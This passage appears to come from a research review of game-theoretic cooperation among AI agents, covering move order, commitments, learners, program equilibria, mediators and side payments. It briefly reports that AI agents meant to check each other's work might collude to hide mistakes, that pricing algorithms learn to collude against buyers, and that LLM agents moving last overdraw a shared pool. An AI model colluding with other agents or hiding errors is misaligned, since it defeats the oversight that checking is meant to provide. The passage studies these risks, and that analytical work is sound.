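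Every group ate fewer meals per time step when its agents took turns. Part of the drop is probably due to having fewer moves, since the researchers' explanation of the results implies that only one agent acted in each step, which would give the group a fifth as many. Per move, four of the five models did better when taking turns. But waiting is still a disadvantage on a server where time matters.

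A simple rule worked much better for Gemini. When the prompt told even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents to take the left first, they moved simultaneously, never deadlocked and ate 0.733 meals per step. The rule breaks the symmetry without making any agent wait, but every agent needs the same rule, so separate developers would have to agree on it.

With a resource that can run out, moving in turn had a very different effect. In Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, four copies of a model draw on a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles after each round, up to a maximum of $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. In one version all four choose simultaneously. In another, three choose first and the fourth, with the same limit of $30 per round, chooses after seeing what they took. The table shows the share of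 five runs in which the pool survived, and the average total payoff:

| Model | Survival, simultaneous | Survival, one agent last | Payoff, simultaneous | Payoff, one agent last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 1,052 | 1,083 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 925 | 942 |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 929 | 704 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 920 | 512 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 1,032 | 195 |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 611 | 312 |

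Incentives within a single round cannot explain the drop, because taking the maximum is dominant under either order. An agent that takes $3 gains 1 point directly and loses 0.75 points through its share of what remains, whatever the others do. Restraint therefore has to come from concern for later rounds. With most of these models, that restraint disappeared when one agent moved last, and the last mover typically took more than its share. The prompts also renamed the agents from four citizens to a boss and three workers, so the order may not account for the whole effect.

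Hasan and BusiReddyGari's experiment and Borah's both used groups made up of copies of a single model, and most of the models are now old. We would learn more about q, the chance that a stranger responds well to what it sees, from a test with agents from different developers.

### Sellers that set prices in turn

Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two competing pricing algorithms that took turns setting prices and learned by Q-learning. They learned to collude, keeping prices above the competitive level. When they had more prices to choose from, they increasingly ended up in price cycles, but these also kept prices above that level.

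This is good for the sellers but not for their customers. Suppose buyers want 12 − p units at a price of p, and production costs nothing. If competition drives the price to 0, buyers gain 72 in total (the amount by which they value the goods above the price) and the sellers earn nothing. If the sellers hold the price at 6, which they count as successful cooperation, they earn 36 together, but the buyers' gain falls by 54, to 18.

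Klein's result does not show that the order caused the high prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) compares it with an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which Q-learners set prices simultaneously and also colluded. The two experiments modelled demand differently, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of moving in turn. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found collusion among more advanced learners that set prices simultaneously, but left the effect of a price leader to future work.

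In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda (2026) simulates sellers that take turns and have equal or unequal memories, and warns that average prices hide a variety of stable prices and cycles.

Separately deployed sellers seem unlikely to learn to collude in this way, and buyers would benefit from that failure to coordinate. *Artificial Collusion* objects that Q-learning reaches collusive prices too slowly to be useful to a firm, and that the simulations commit competitors to the same algorithm. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes a test in which sellers moved in turn and a faster learner exploited a slower one instead of colluding with it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* mentions research in which collusion broke down once the learned policies were used outside their training environment.

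### Who sets the order, and who wants to go first

In all these experiments, the software enforced the order. On a real server, an operator would have to hold back each agent's choice until its turn, report earlier choices accurately and stop agents from revising them. The operator would also have to decide which agent goes first, and the agents may have strong preferences about that.

On the two-agent shared server, the leader receives 18 and the follower 9 if both respond optimally. Leading is therefore worth 9 more than following, and without an operator the agents might waste much of that difference racing to be first. If the operator tossed a coin to choose the leader, each agent would receive 13.5 on average, less than the 16 each receives when they choose simultaneously, so both would reject the order if they had to decide before the toss.

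In the protocol game, agents that doubt each other would rather follow. A follower that responds well gets at least 3, but a leader that adopts the new protocol risks receiving 0. Each agent might wait indefinitely for the other to move. An operator could name a leader, but that agent would still do better to keep the old protocol if q is below 0.75.

On roads, the advantage of moving first depends on foresight. Groenland and Schäfer show that on their simplest networks without ties, an agent that moves first and anticipates everyone gets the lowest delay. Anticipating some of the later drivers can be worse than anticipating fewer. Suppose four drivers choose between two roads, and with x drivers the delay is x on one road and x + 0.5 on the other. Two drivers end up on each road. If the first driver anticipates one later driver, it takes the faster road and has a delay of 2. If it anticipates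 two, it expects the faster road to fill up, takes the other and has a delay of 2.5. If it anticipates all three, its delay is 2 again. With two identical roads and an odd number of drivers, going first can be a disadvantage, because later drivers can break ties so that the first driver's road ends up busier.

An operator that knows the payoffs can sometimes choose an order that suits every agent. In Liu and colleagues' example, each agent receives 40 if the row agent leads and 20 if the column agent does. A first-come, first-served rule would put the row agent first only by chance.

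## When does one agent's visible commitment help the others?

An unconditional commitment is a binding choice that an agent makes in advance and keeps whatever the others do. It has much the same effect as moving first but is more flexible, because an agent can also commit to a lottery over actions or to a policy for many rounds.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit the economist Thomas Schelling with two conditions for a commitment to be worth making: it must be irreversible, and the other side must reliably learn of it. The two-agent shared server shows why the first condition matters. Suppose one agent announces a load of 6, and the other believes it and chooses 3. The first agent could then earn 20.25 instead of 18 by lowering its load to 4.5. A follower that foresees this will ignore the announcement unless the leader can't lower its load.

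A policy frozen at release is only a limited commitment. Nothing that happens on the server can change its rule, but its owner can replace it later, and the agents it meets may be unable to tell whether it is frozen.

### What the leader gains

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, studied two-player games in which the leader commits to a strategy, possibly a lottery, and the follower plays a best response. They proved that leading is never a disadvantage, in the sense that the leader's possible payoffs are at least as high as its Nash and correlated equilibrium payoffs. This is mainly because the leader can always commit to its part of an equilibrium, and the follower's part is then still a best response. According to their earlier *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), the leader has a single possible payoff unless the game contains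 special ties, so in most games it does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium.

This result is only about the leader. The example that Liu and colleagues used to study move order shows how differently the follower can fare:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

Both agents receive 20 if they choose simultaneously and 40 if the row agent commits to Top. Suppose the row agent instead commits to a lottery with a 35% chance of Top. Left gives the column agent 14 on average and Right gives it 13, so it chooses Left, and the row agent averages 66. Total welfare is 80, the highest possible and twice the level under simultaneous choice, but the column agent gets less than the 20 it would receive without commitment. The more powerful form of commitment, to a lottery rather than a single action, therefore benefits only the row agent.

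In finite two-player games without ties, *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that if the leader's best commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's response form a Nash equilibrium. If they did not, the leader could earn more by moving a little probability to an action that does better against the same response, because the follower would not change its response to such a small shift. Such a commitment therefore only selects among equilibria that the agents could have reached without it. That is enough in the protocol game, where a leader that commits to the new protocol raises both agents' payoffs from 3 to 4. In the prisoner's dilemma there is no better equilibrium to select, and a player that commits to cooperate receives 0.

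On the shared server, loads are continuous and the follower adjusts to every small change, so commitment can lead to outcomes that are not equilibria:

| Leader's committed load | Follower's response | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 20.25 | 33.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 | 27 |

If the leader commits to a load of 3, its equal share of the efficient total, the follower increases its own load to use part of the capacity this frees, and the leader earns 13.5. The leader would earn 16 without any commitment and 18 by committing to 6, so it has no reason to commit to 3. Randomising doesn't help the leader here either, because the follower responds only to the average load and the variation lowers the leader's payoff.

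Restraint by the leader raises welfare, and the unconditional commitment that helps the group most is for the leader to leave the server altogether. But this works well only with a single follower. If one of ten agents withdraws, the other nine expand, and welfare rises from 11.9 to just under 13. The agent that withdrew gives up 1.19.

A similar conflict appears in a model of trade between a country that sells a natural resource and one that buys it. *Welfare Implications of Leadership in a Resource Market Under Bilateral Monopoly* finds that a country gains from leading if it can commit for the whole period, but world welfare is then strictly lower than in the Nash equilibrium. A country that can lead only one stage at a time may not gain from leading, but world welfare is higher than under whole-period commitment, whichever country leads.

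### An operator that controls part of the traffic

The other agents are more likely to benefit if the leader cares about everyone's delay. Korilis, Lazar and Orda (1997) proposed that a network manager could route the traffic it controls to improve the result for the whole network, even while all other users choose selfishly. Roughgarden (2004) then asked how close to the optimum such a manager can get.

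The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers, each a negligible share of the traffic, choose between two roads. One road always has a delay of 1, and the other has a delay equal to the share of drivers on it. The second road is never slower than the first, so everyone takes it, and everyone's delay is 1. The average delay would be lowest if half the drivers took each road. Half would then have a delay of 1 and half a delay of 1/2, for an average of 3/4.

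Suppose an operator controls half the traffic and commits all of it to the constant road. The other half takes the variable road and has a delay of 1/2, so the average delay is the optimal 3/4. The operator's own vehicles still have a delay of 1, so the commitment is a Pareto improvement. Committing a smaller share also helps. The average delay is 0.91 with a tenth of the traffic committed to the constant road and about 0.81 with a quarter.

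This remedy works even if the other drivers don't observe the commitment, believe it or reason about it, because the variable road is at least as fast whatever anyone does. Frozen policies that always take the variable road would do as well as drivers that plan ahead.

The operator needs a reason to accept the slower road. A company that controlled half the traffic and cared only about its own vehicles would split them equally between the two roads. Its vehicles' average travel time would be 0.875, everyone else's 0.75, and the overall average about 0.81. Even this selfish fleet improves on traffic in which every vehicle chooses for itself, because the company takes into account the delay its vehicles cause each other. To reach the optimum, it would have to give up its own vehicles' share of the improvement.

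The guarantees for other networks depend heavily on their shape. The bounds below, from *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer) and *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games* (Swamy), cap the ratio of total delay to the minimum possible when a public-spirited operator controls a share α of the traffic. They all assume that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, that everyone has the same start and destination, and that the remaining drivers settle at an equilibrium.

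| Network | Bound | With half the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel roads, straight-line delays | 4/(3 + α) | 1.14 |
| Parallel roads, any increasing delays | 1/α | 2 |
| Roads joined end to end or side by side | 1 + 1/α | 3 |
| Any network | none that depends only on α | no limit |

The second and third bounds are impressive because, without an operator, selfish traffic in those settings can have a delay arbitrarily many times the minimum. For parallel roads, Swamy also proves a bound for any class of delays. If selfish drivers alone have at most ρ times the minimum delay, an operator who controls a fraction α of the traffic can reduce this to at most α + (1 − α)ρ times the minimum. For instance, when ρ is 3, controlling half the traffic lowers the bound to 2.

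Bonifaci and colleagues proved the negative result with a network of k districts in a row. In the efficient outcome, some drivers take a through route that crosses one link in each district and has no delay. The rest each take a local road in one district, with a delay of 1. But local drivers can cut across the link that the through route uses, and they do so until that link is as slow as the local road. The operator can prevent this only by filling the local roads with its own traffic. If it controls half of all traffic, it can fill at most two thirds of the local roads, so the through route has a delay of at least about k/3. With 90 districts, that delay is at least about 30, while the average delay in the efficient outcome is at most 0.75.

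An operator that cared only about its own vehicles could not protect them from delay in this network either. Bonifaci and colleagues mention a navigation company that minimises only its customers' travel time, and prove that this time can also be any number of times larger than the optimal total. Drivers leave the slow through route for the roads to the districts until those roads are slow too.

Extra capacity is a more dependable complement. Bonifaci and colleagues give a simple routing strategy that works in every network, as long as the comparison is with the optimum for heavier traffic. If the operator controls a share α of the traffic, total delay is at most that of perfectly coordinated traffic with demand multiplied by 1 + √(1 − α). Under the standard formula for delay in a queue, the operator can therefore match the original network's optimum by expanding every link's capacity by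 the same factor. Doubling capacity is enough if it controls no traffic, adding 71% is enough if it controls half, and adding 50% is enough if it controls three quarters.

An operator can also commit to a toll. Swamy points out that an operator can route its own traffic without using money or communicating with the other users, but that tolls can always produce the optimal flow, even when large users divide their traffic among several routes. On Pigou's roads, a toll equivalent to 1/2 unit of time on the variable road would split the drivers equally. Each driver's delay and toll would then add up to 1, so the drivers would gain nothing unless the operator returned the revenue. If the operator instead moved its own traffic off the variable road, the other drivers would keep the whole benefit.

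### Commitments that others see imperfectly

So far, followers that needed to know the commitment have seen it exactly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight error in observation eliminates the leader's advantage. Huck and Müller tested this with a game like his, in which the leader chooses whether to push or hold back, and the follower whether to yield or stand firm:

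| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pushes | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader holds back | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader pushes and the follower yields. If the follower can't see it, the leader's dominant strategy is to hold back, and the follower stands firm. Visible commitment therefore raises the leader's payoff from 3.20 to 4.80, but it halves the follower's payoff and lowers welfare from 8 to 7.20.

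Now suppose the follower sees a signal that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will push, it must treat any contrary signal as an error and yield anyway. But then the leader can hold back and collect 6.40, so the follower was wrong to be certain. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, the leader holds back and the follower ignores the signal. More generally, the equilibria without randomisation in Bagwell's model with noise are the same as those of simultaneous choice.

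Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on excluding randomised strategies. In Huck and Müller's version, the leader can push 99% of the time. A signal that it held back is then as likely to be true as false, so the follower is indifferent about how to respond. If the follower stands firm after about half of these signals, the leader has no reason to hold back more often. As the observation error shrinks, this equilibrium approaches the one with perfect observation.

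Huck and Müller had 120 students play the game for five rounds with changing partners. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders in each group pushed:

| Chance of a wrong signal | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 18 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 14 |

With experience, the groups with noisy signals moved toward the outcome that favours the leader, contrary to Bagwell's prediction. One experiment with students is weak evidence about software agents, but it suggests that the leader's advantage can persist despite some noise. In this game, that advantage leaves the follower worse off than it would be in the outcome Bagwell predicted.

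In the protocol game, by contrast, adopting the new protocol together remains an equilibrium under slight noise, because a follower that is certain the leader has adopted it will ignore a signal to the contrary. But keeping the old protocol also becomes an equilibrium again, since a follower that is certain the leader has kept it will ignore a true signal of adoption. With a 1% error rate, this second equilibrium requires extreme confidence. A follower that gave adoption even a 3% chance beforehand would raise its estimate above the required 75% on seeing the signal, and would adopt. So a noisy commitment should still help unless the follower's policy is close to ignoring the leader.

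Observing another agent can also use resources, such as the computing time needed to inspect its published policy. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if observing reduces the follower's payoff even slightly, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the leader's choice were invisible. A follower that already knows what the leader will do has no reason to check, and a leader that nobody checks has no reason to keep to the commitment. In that analysis, commitment regains its value if followers make occasional mistakes. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that commitment can also keep its value, in an equilibrium with randomisation, when the follower can choose how precise a signal to acquire. With more than two players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player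 Games*, prove that in almost all games at least one outcome of perfect observation survives small noise, although it need not be the one the leader prefers.

With learned policies, the difficulty is usually more basic, because the follower sees only a sample of actions. In the game where the row agent commits to Top 35% of the time, Left is the best response only if the true frequency of Top is above a third. A follower would need about 3,300 observations to distinguish 35% from a third at two standard errors. If the leader instead played Top half the time, 36 observations would be enough, but the leader would average 60 instead of 66, and the follower 20 instead of 14. A leader that needs followers to recognize its commitment quickly therefore has a selfish reason to leave them a larger share.

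Samples also reveal a policy only for the inputs that came up. An agent that has kept its load low for a month of light traffic has not shown what it will do on a busy day, and the record does not prevent its owner from changing the policy.

### Followers that learn from repetition

A follower that is not told about a commitment can still learn to respond to it if the leader keeps to it for long enough. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that a learner can correctly treat other agents as a fixed part of its environment when they are frozen, but not while they are learning. The follower can therefore treat a leader that plays the same strategy in every round as a fixed part of its environment.

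*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that a leader facing any no-regret learner can eventually bring its average payoff as close as it likes to the payoff from its best visible commitment. The leader does this by repeating a strategy very close to that commitment, changed slightly so that the desired response is strictly better for the learner than the alternatives. A learner that kept choosing anything else would build up regret. The proof requires that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) gives a similar guarantee, under mild conditions, for learners whose payoffs also depend on private information.

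In the protocol game, both agents end up better off, but only the leader loses points during the transition. Suppose both have kept the old protocol for 100 rounds, and the follower chooses whichever protocol would have earned more over the whole history. The old protocol is 300 points ahead when the leader switches, and the new one gains only 1 point on it per round, so the follower takes 300 rounds to switch. The leader earns 0 in those rounds, 900 points less than if it had kept the old protocol, and needs another 900 rounds at 4 points instead of 3 to recover them. If the leader had announced the switch beforehand and the follower had believed it, the leader would have avoided the whole loss.

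On the shared server, repeating a load of 6 helps the leader at the follower's expense, just as moving first does. If there are two followers and both keep their regret low, each learns to use 2. The leader then earns 12 and each follower earns 4, whereas each of the three would have earned 9 without a leader.

The leader can earn more than V against some learners. Deng and colleagues prove this for games in which the learner has at least three actions and its algorithm is mean-based, meaning it nearly always plays whatever has done best over the whole past. Multiplicative weights and several other popular algorithms are mean-based. The leader can create a misleading history, then change its play and exploit the learner's slow response.

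For example, suppose the follower on the shared server always responds to the leader's average past load. The leader uses 8 for the first half of a long run and 5 for the second. The follower uses 2 in the first half. In the second half, the best response to the leader's current load would be 3.5, but the follower's load rises only gradually, to 2.75, because the average still includes the earlier high loads. The leader averages about 19.3, more than the 18 it could get from the best fixed load, and the follower averages about 7.6. The follower has no regret, because the best fixed load in hindsight, 2.75, would have earned it the same amount. If the follower responded only to the leader's last load, the leader could average no more than 18.

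Low swap regret gives the same protection in general. Deng and colleagues prove that the leader can't average more than V against a learner without swap regret. Whenever the learner plays a given action, that action must be a best response to the leader's average play over those rounds, or the learner would have swap regret. The leader therefore earns no more in those rounds than it could by committing to that average. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner that has only two actions or is playing a game whose payoffs always add up to the same total.

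This protection only prevents the leader from taking more than an open commitment would give it, so the follower on the shared server still ends up with 9. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) recounts that, without this protection, a seller in an auction can extract almost all the welfare from a buyer that uses a mean-based algorithm. The same paper proves that planning the best full course of play against a particular learner can be computationally hard, whereas finding the best fixed commitment in a two-player game is easy. That hardness makes perfect exploitation less likely, but the switch from 8 to 5 shows that a leader can profit without a perfect plan.

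The leader's guarantee is weaker against several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which a leader facing two no-regret learners earns less than V, which assumes that the followers reach a Nash equilibrium. Learners can settle into correlated behaviour instead, so the leader can count only on a lower value that allows for this.

### Followers with unknown payoffs

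A leader choosing a commitment has to know how followers will respond, which depends on payoffs that separate developers may keep private. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that no method of steering works against every no-regret learner with unknown payoffs. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the leader uses, it loses a fixed amount of payoff per round against some no-regret learner in one of the games, because it can't find out in time which game it is in.

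The leader can steer the learner again if it can estimate the payoffs in a share of the rounds that shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar show how to do this for two kinds of learner. The first has two actions and changes its strategy only in directions that raise its payoff. The second uses a standard gradient method whose settings the leader knows. The leader first experiments, then commits to a strategy that leaves a margin for errors in its estimates. They measure success by the leader's payoff alone.

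A leader that meets a different follower each round has a harder task. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that followers see the commitment and respond optimally, but that the leader doesn't know what types of follower exist. If the leader sees only their actions, its total loss compared with the best commitment can grow exponentially with the number of digits needed to write down the followers' payoffs. This is because only a tiny range of commitments may produce the desired response, and the leader can't learn where that range is by trying commitments outside it. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the worst-case loss is on the order of 2⁶⁴. If the leader learns each follower's type after the round, the loss grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds.

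In the protocol game, this is a reason for agents to disclose their payoffs. A leader that learns that the follower can switch will adopt the new protocol, and both gain. On the shared server, however, a follower may prefer to mislead the leader. Suppose it behaves as if a unit of work were worth 2 more to it than it is. A leader that believes this expects a higher load from the follower and commits to 5 instead of 6. The follower then chooses a load of 4.5, consistent with its pretence, and earns 11.25 instead of 9. The leader's payoff drops from 18 to 12.5, and welfare drops from 27 to 23.75.

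Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, examined followers that plan ahead in this way. A seller facing a patient buyer with a fixed private valuation can't gain by learning from past purchases, because the buyer adjusts its purchases to influence later prices. The seller does best by charging the same price every time. Albert and colleagues show that pricing is an exception. In games with randomly drawn payoffs, the chance that a leader can profit from learning approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows. They too count only the leader's gain, and results for random payoffs may not apply to servers and roads.

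Their result requires the leader to commit in advance to how it will use what it learns. Without that commitment, followers face the ratchet effect, in which a firm holds back output because a good year would lead the regulator or buyer to demand more the next year. An agent that can finish its work on half its server quota likewise has reason to use all of it if the operator might otherwise cut the quota next month. If the operator committed to leaving quotas unchanged for a year, the agent could safely use less during that time, and the other agents could use the spare capacity.

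## Can conditional commitments, contracts and mediators do more?

If one agent on the shared server promises to hold back no matter what the other agent does, the other uses the capacity this frees. A conditional commitment avoids this problem because the first agent holds back only as long as the other does.

Suppose one of two agents binds itself to a load of 3 if the other takes 3, and to a load of 6 otherwise. If the other agent takes 3, each receives 3 times 6, or 18. If it picks any other load y, it receives y times (6 − y), which is less than 9. The other agent therefore takes 3, and welfare reaches its maximum of 36. The committed agent earns the same 18 as a leader that commits to 6 unconditionally, but its partner earns 18 instead of 9.

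In the prisoner's dilemma, one player can bind itself to cooperate if the other does and to defect otherwise. The other player then receives 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so both cooperate.

A milder threat also works on the server. If the committed agent falls back to a load of 4, the other agent can get at most 16 by deviating, which is still less than 18. This threat is also safer against unfamiliar agents. Against a frozen policy that always uses 4, an agent that threatened 4 earns 16, as it would have without any commitment, while an agent that threatened 6 earns 12. In the protocol game, an agent that binds itself to adopt the new protocol only if the other does receives 4 or 3 and never 0, so it doesn't need the 75% confidence that an unconditional leader needs.

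The committed agent need not offer equal terms, though. It could bind itself to a load of 5.9 if the other agent takes 0.1, and to 12 otherwise. The other agent would receive 0.6 by complying and at most 0 by refusing, so it would comply and leave the first agent with 35.4. This outcome is as efficient as the equal one.

### When both agents set conditions

In all these examples, the committed agent sees the other's action before it acts. If each agent conditions its action on the other's, the result may be undefined. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Two players in the prisoner's dilemma who promise to match each other could keep their promises by both cooperating or both defecting, so the promises don't determine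 the outcome.

Kalai and colleagues' solution is to condition each player's commitment on the other's, which exists before anyone acts. In their example, a divorcing couple faces a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, a flexible lawyer or no lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, and a flexible one cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If one spouse hires a flexible lawyer, the other receives 2 by doing the same and at most 1 otherwise, so it is an equilibrium for both to hire flexible lawyers. It is also an equilibrium for both to hire tough lawyers, because neither spouse can get more than 1 against a tough lawyer.

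Software can use its own code as the commitment. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 model, two players each submit a program, and each program reads the other before choosing a strategy. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of Tennenholtz's programs cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each receives 2. If only one does, the program defects and the other player receives at most 1.

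This is little use to separate developers, since a single extra comment in one program would end cooperation. A more robust program searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none, so nobody can exploit it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, showed that two such programs cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other before it can cooperate. They also warn that the outcomes of games between programs that read each other's code remain counterintuitive and poorly understood. Proofs of this kind suit short programs much better than large neural networks.

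Deployed agents will usually know only part of how the others work, such as which company made them. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) modelled programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information increased both the cooperation that could be sustained in equilibrium and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs spread. They treat this as a warning, because AI agents meant to check each other's work might cooperate to hide mistakes.

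### Too many equilibria

Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any two-player game with finitely many actions, there is a set of optional conditional commitments whose equilibria include every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other could hold it to. In their construction, each player submits a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two lotteries are identical, the fractional part of the numbers' sum determines which outcome the lottery selects. Neither player can bias the draw if the other picks its number at random. If the lotteries differ, each player plays its fallback action, which it chooses to hold down the other's payoff.

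The joint lottery matters in games where someone has to give way. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, two players each receive 2 if both fight. If only one fights, that player receives 10 and the other 0, and if neither fights, both receive 0. Fighting is dominant, so without commitments each gets 2. A joint lottery that picks one player to fight, with equal chances, gives each an average of 5. If the players instead randomised independently with the same probability, as a pair of Tennenholtz's programs could, each would average at most 3.125.

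The same freedom makes these results a poor guide to what agents will do. On the two-agent server, either agent can hold the other to 0 by threatening a load of 12, so conditional commitments can sustain any feasible payoffs above 0. For example, suppose each agent commits to use 5.9 if the other makes the same commitment, and 12 otherwise. Both then receive 1.18, and neither gains by changing its commitment alone, although each would earn 16 without commitments. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that always defect are still a program equilibrium.

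Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require a high degree of coordination. They compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of blank contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They expect that people who can talk to each other will manage this. Separately built agents would need a common format for proposals and a shared way to choose among them.

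Some of the equilibria are also bad for everyone else. Kalai and colleagues note that if sellers promise to match any competitor's price, charging the monopoly price can become a dominant strategy for all of them.

### Letting a mediator act

A mediator is a third party that agents can authorise to act for them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in which the mediator chooses actions according to which agents have delegated to it. If its plan is public, agents know in advance what it would do in every case. *CoopEval* gives the example of drivers who let a navigation system choose their routes.

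In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting oneself, and it gives a payoff of 2 instead of 1 if the other player also delegates. A mediator that could only recommend cooperation would not be enough.

With ten agents on the shared server, a mediator could give each a load of 0.6 if all delegate, and otherwise give those that delegate the equilibrium load of about 1.09. All ten would delegate, and each would earn 3.6 instead of 1.19. But a single agent that never delegates would bring everyone back to the equilibrium. If each agent independently had a 95% chance of delegating, all ten would delegate only about 60% of the time.

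The mediator could instead maximize the total payoff of the agents that delegate to it. If nine delegated, it would treat them as one large agent facing the outsider. The nine would use 4 between them, and the outsider would also use 4. The nine would earn about 1.78 each, more than 1.19. But the outsider would earn 16, compared with 3.6 if it joined, so each agent would earn more by being the only one to stay out.

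### Paying each other to cooperate

Agents can also agree to change the payoffs. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that a defector must pay a cooperating partner 1.5. If one defects and the other cooperates, both end up with 1.5. Against a cooperator, cooperating now yields 2 and defecting yields 1.5. Against a defector, cooperating yields 1.5 and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is the dominant strategy.

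This works if both players must agree to the contract. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that it can go badly wrong if each player makes its own binding promises, without limit and simultaneously. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate the problem with a version of the game of chicken:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
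|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Row goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

Welfare is highest, at 3, when the row player swerves and the column player goes straight. If the row player promises to pay the column player 20 for that outcome, its own payoff there falls to −19, so it does better by going straight whatever the column player does. The column player's best response is then to swerve, which gives the row player 2 and the column player 0. The promise commits the row player to going straight, so it never pays the 20.

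In the prisoner's dilemma, the damage depends on the payoffs. Suppose a lone defector received 3.5 instead of 3. One player could make cooperation prohibitively expensive for itself in the same way, then offer its partner slightly more than 1 to cooperate anyway. The partner would accept, and the defector would keep almost 2.5, more than the 2 it would get if both cooperated.

Promises can also leave the recipient worse off. In another of Geffner and colleagues' examples, two players each receive 0 if both choose A and −2 if they choose differently. If both choose B, the first receives 10 and the second −3. A promised payment of 1 from the first player to the second is enough to make joint B an equilibrium, with payoffs of 9 and −2, and the first player has no reason to offer more. The total payoff rises from 0 to 7, but the second player's falls from 0 to −2.

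Geffner and colleagues' remedy is to make promises gradually. In each stage, every player can add a binding promise for each outcome, up to a small fixed cap. Everyone sees the new promises and votes on whether to continue, and any objection ends the process. In the example above, with a cap of 1, the first player can promise one more unit for joint B in each of six stages, until the payoffs there are 4 and 3. If either player departs from this plan, the other stops the process and chooses A. The cap makes this threat credible, because no single stage can change the payoffs enough to stop joint A from being an equilibrium.

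They prove that this works for any number of players in any finite game, if the cap is small enough. The players can reach any division of the maximum welfare that gives each of them more than they would get in some non-degenerate equilibrium, roughly one that survives small changes to the payoffs. If the equilibrium were degenerate, one player might use a tiny promise to destroy it, and the others could no longer rely on it as a threat. The scheme also assumes that players know the payoffs, can transfer them and cannot break their promises. It can take many stages, since halving the cap roughly doubles the number of stages.

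The players still have to choose among the possible divisions of the gain. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as an equal split, when there is no explicit agreement. They also argue that a failed negotiation does limited harm, because any player can stop after the first small promises. They concede that none of this guarantees an efficient outcome.

An operator can sometimes steer agents by promising payments that it never has to make. In the protocol game, it could promise 3.5 to any agent that adopts the new protocol alone. Adopting would then yield 4 if the other agent also adopted and 3.5 if it didn't, compared with 3 for keeping the old protocol, so both agents would adopt and the operator would pay nothing. If one agent's policy were frozen on the old protocol, the operator would have to pay the other. Madmon and Tennenholtz use this kind of payment to settle which communication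 format two agents adopt.

They also use data from negotiations between language models to calculate how vouchers affect the choice of bargaining agents. The platform recommends a model to each of two firms and gives them vouchers only if both follow the recommendation. In equilibrium this raises welfare by about 29.6%, while the vouchers cost about 10% of the original welfare. Subtracting that whole cost leaves a gain of about 20%. They point out that such payments need a central authority to enforce them, which open-source and decentralised systems often lack.

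### Contracts between learning agents

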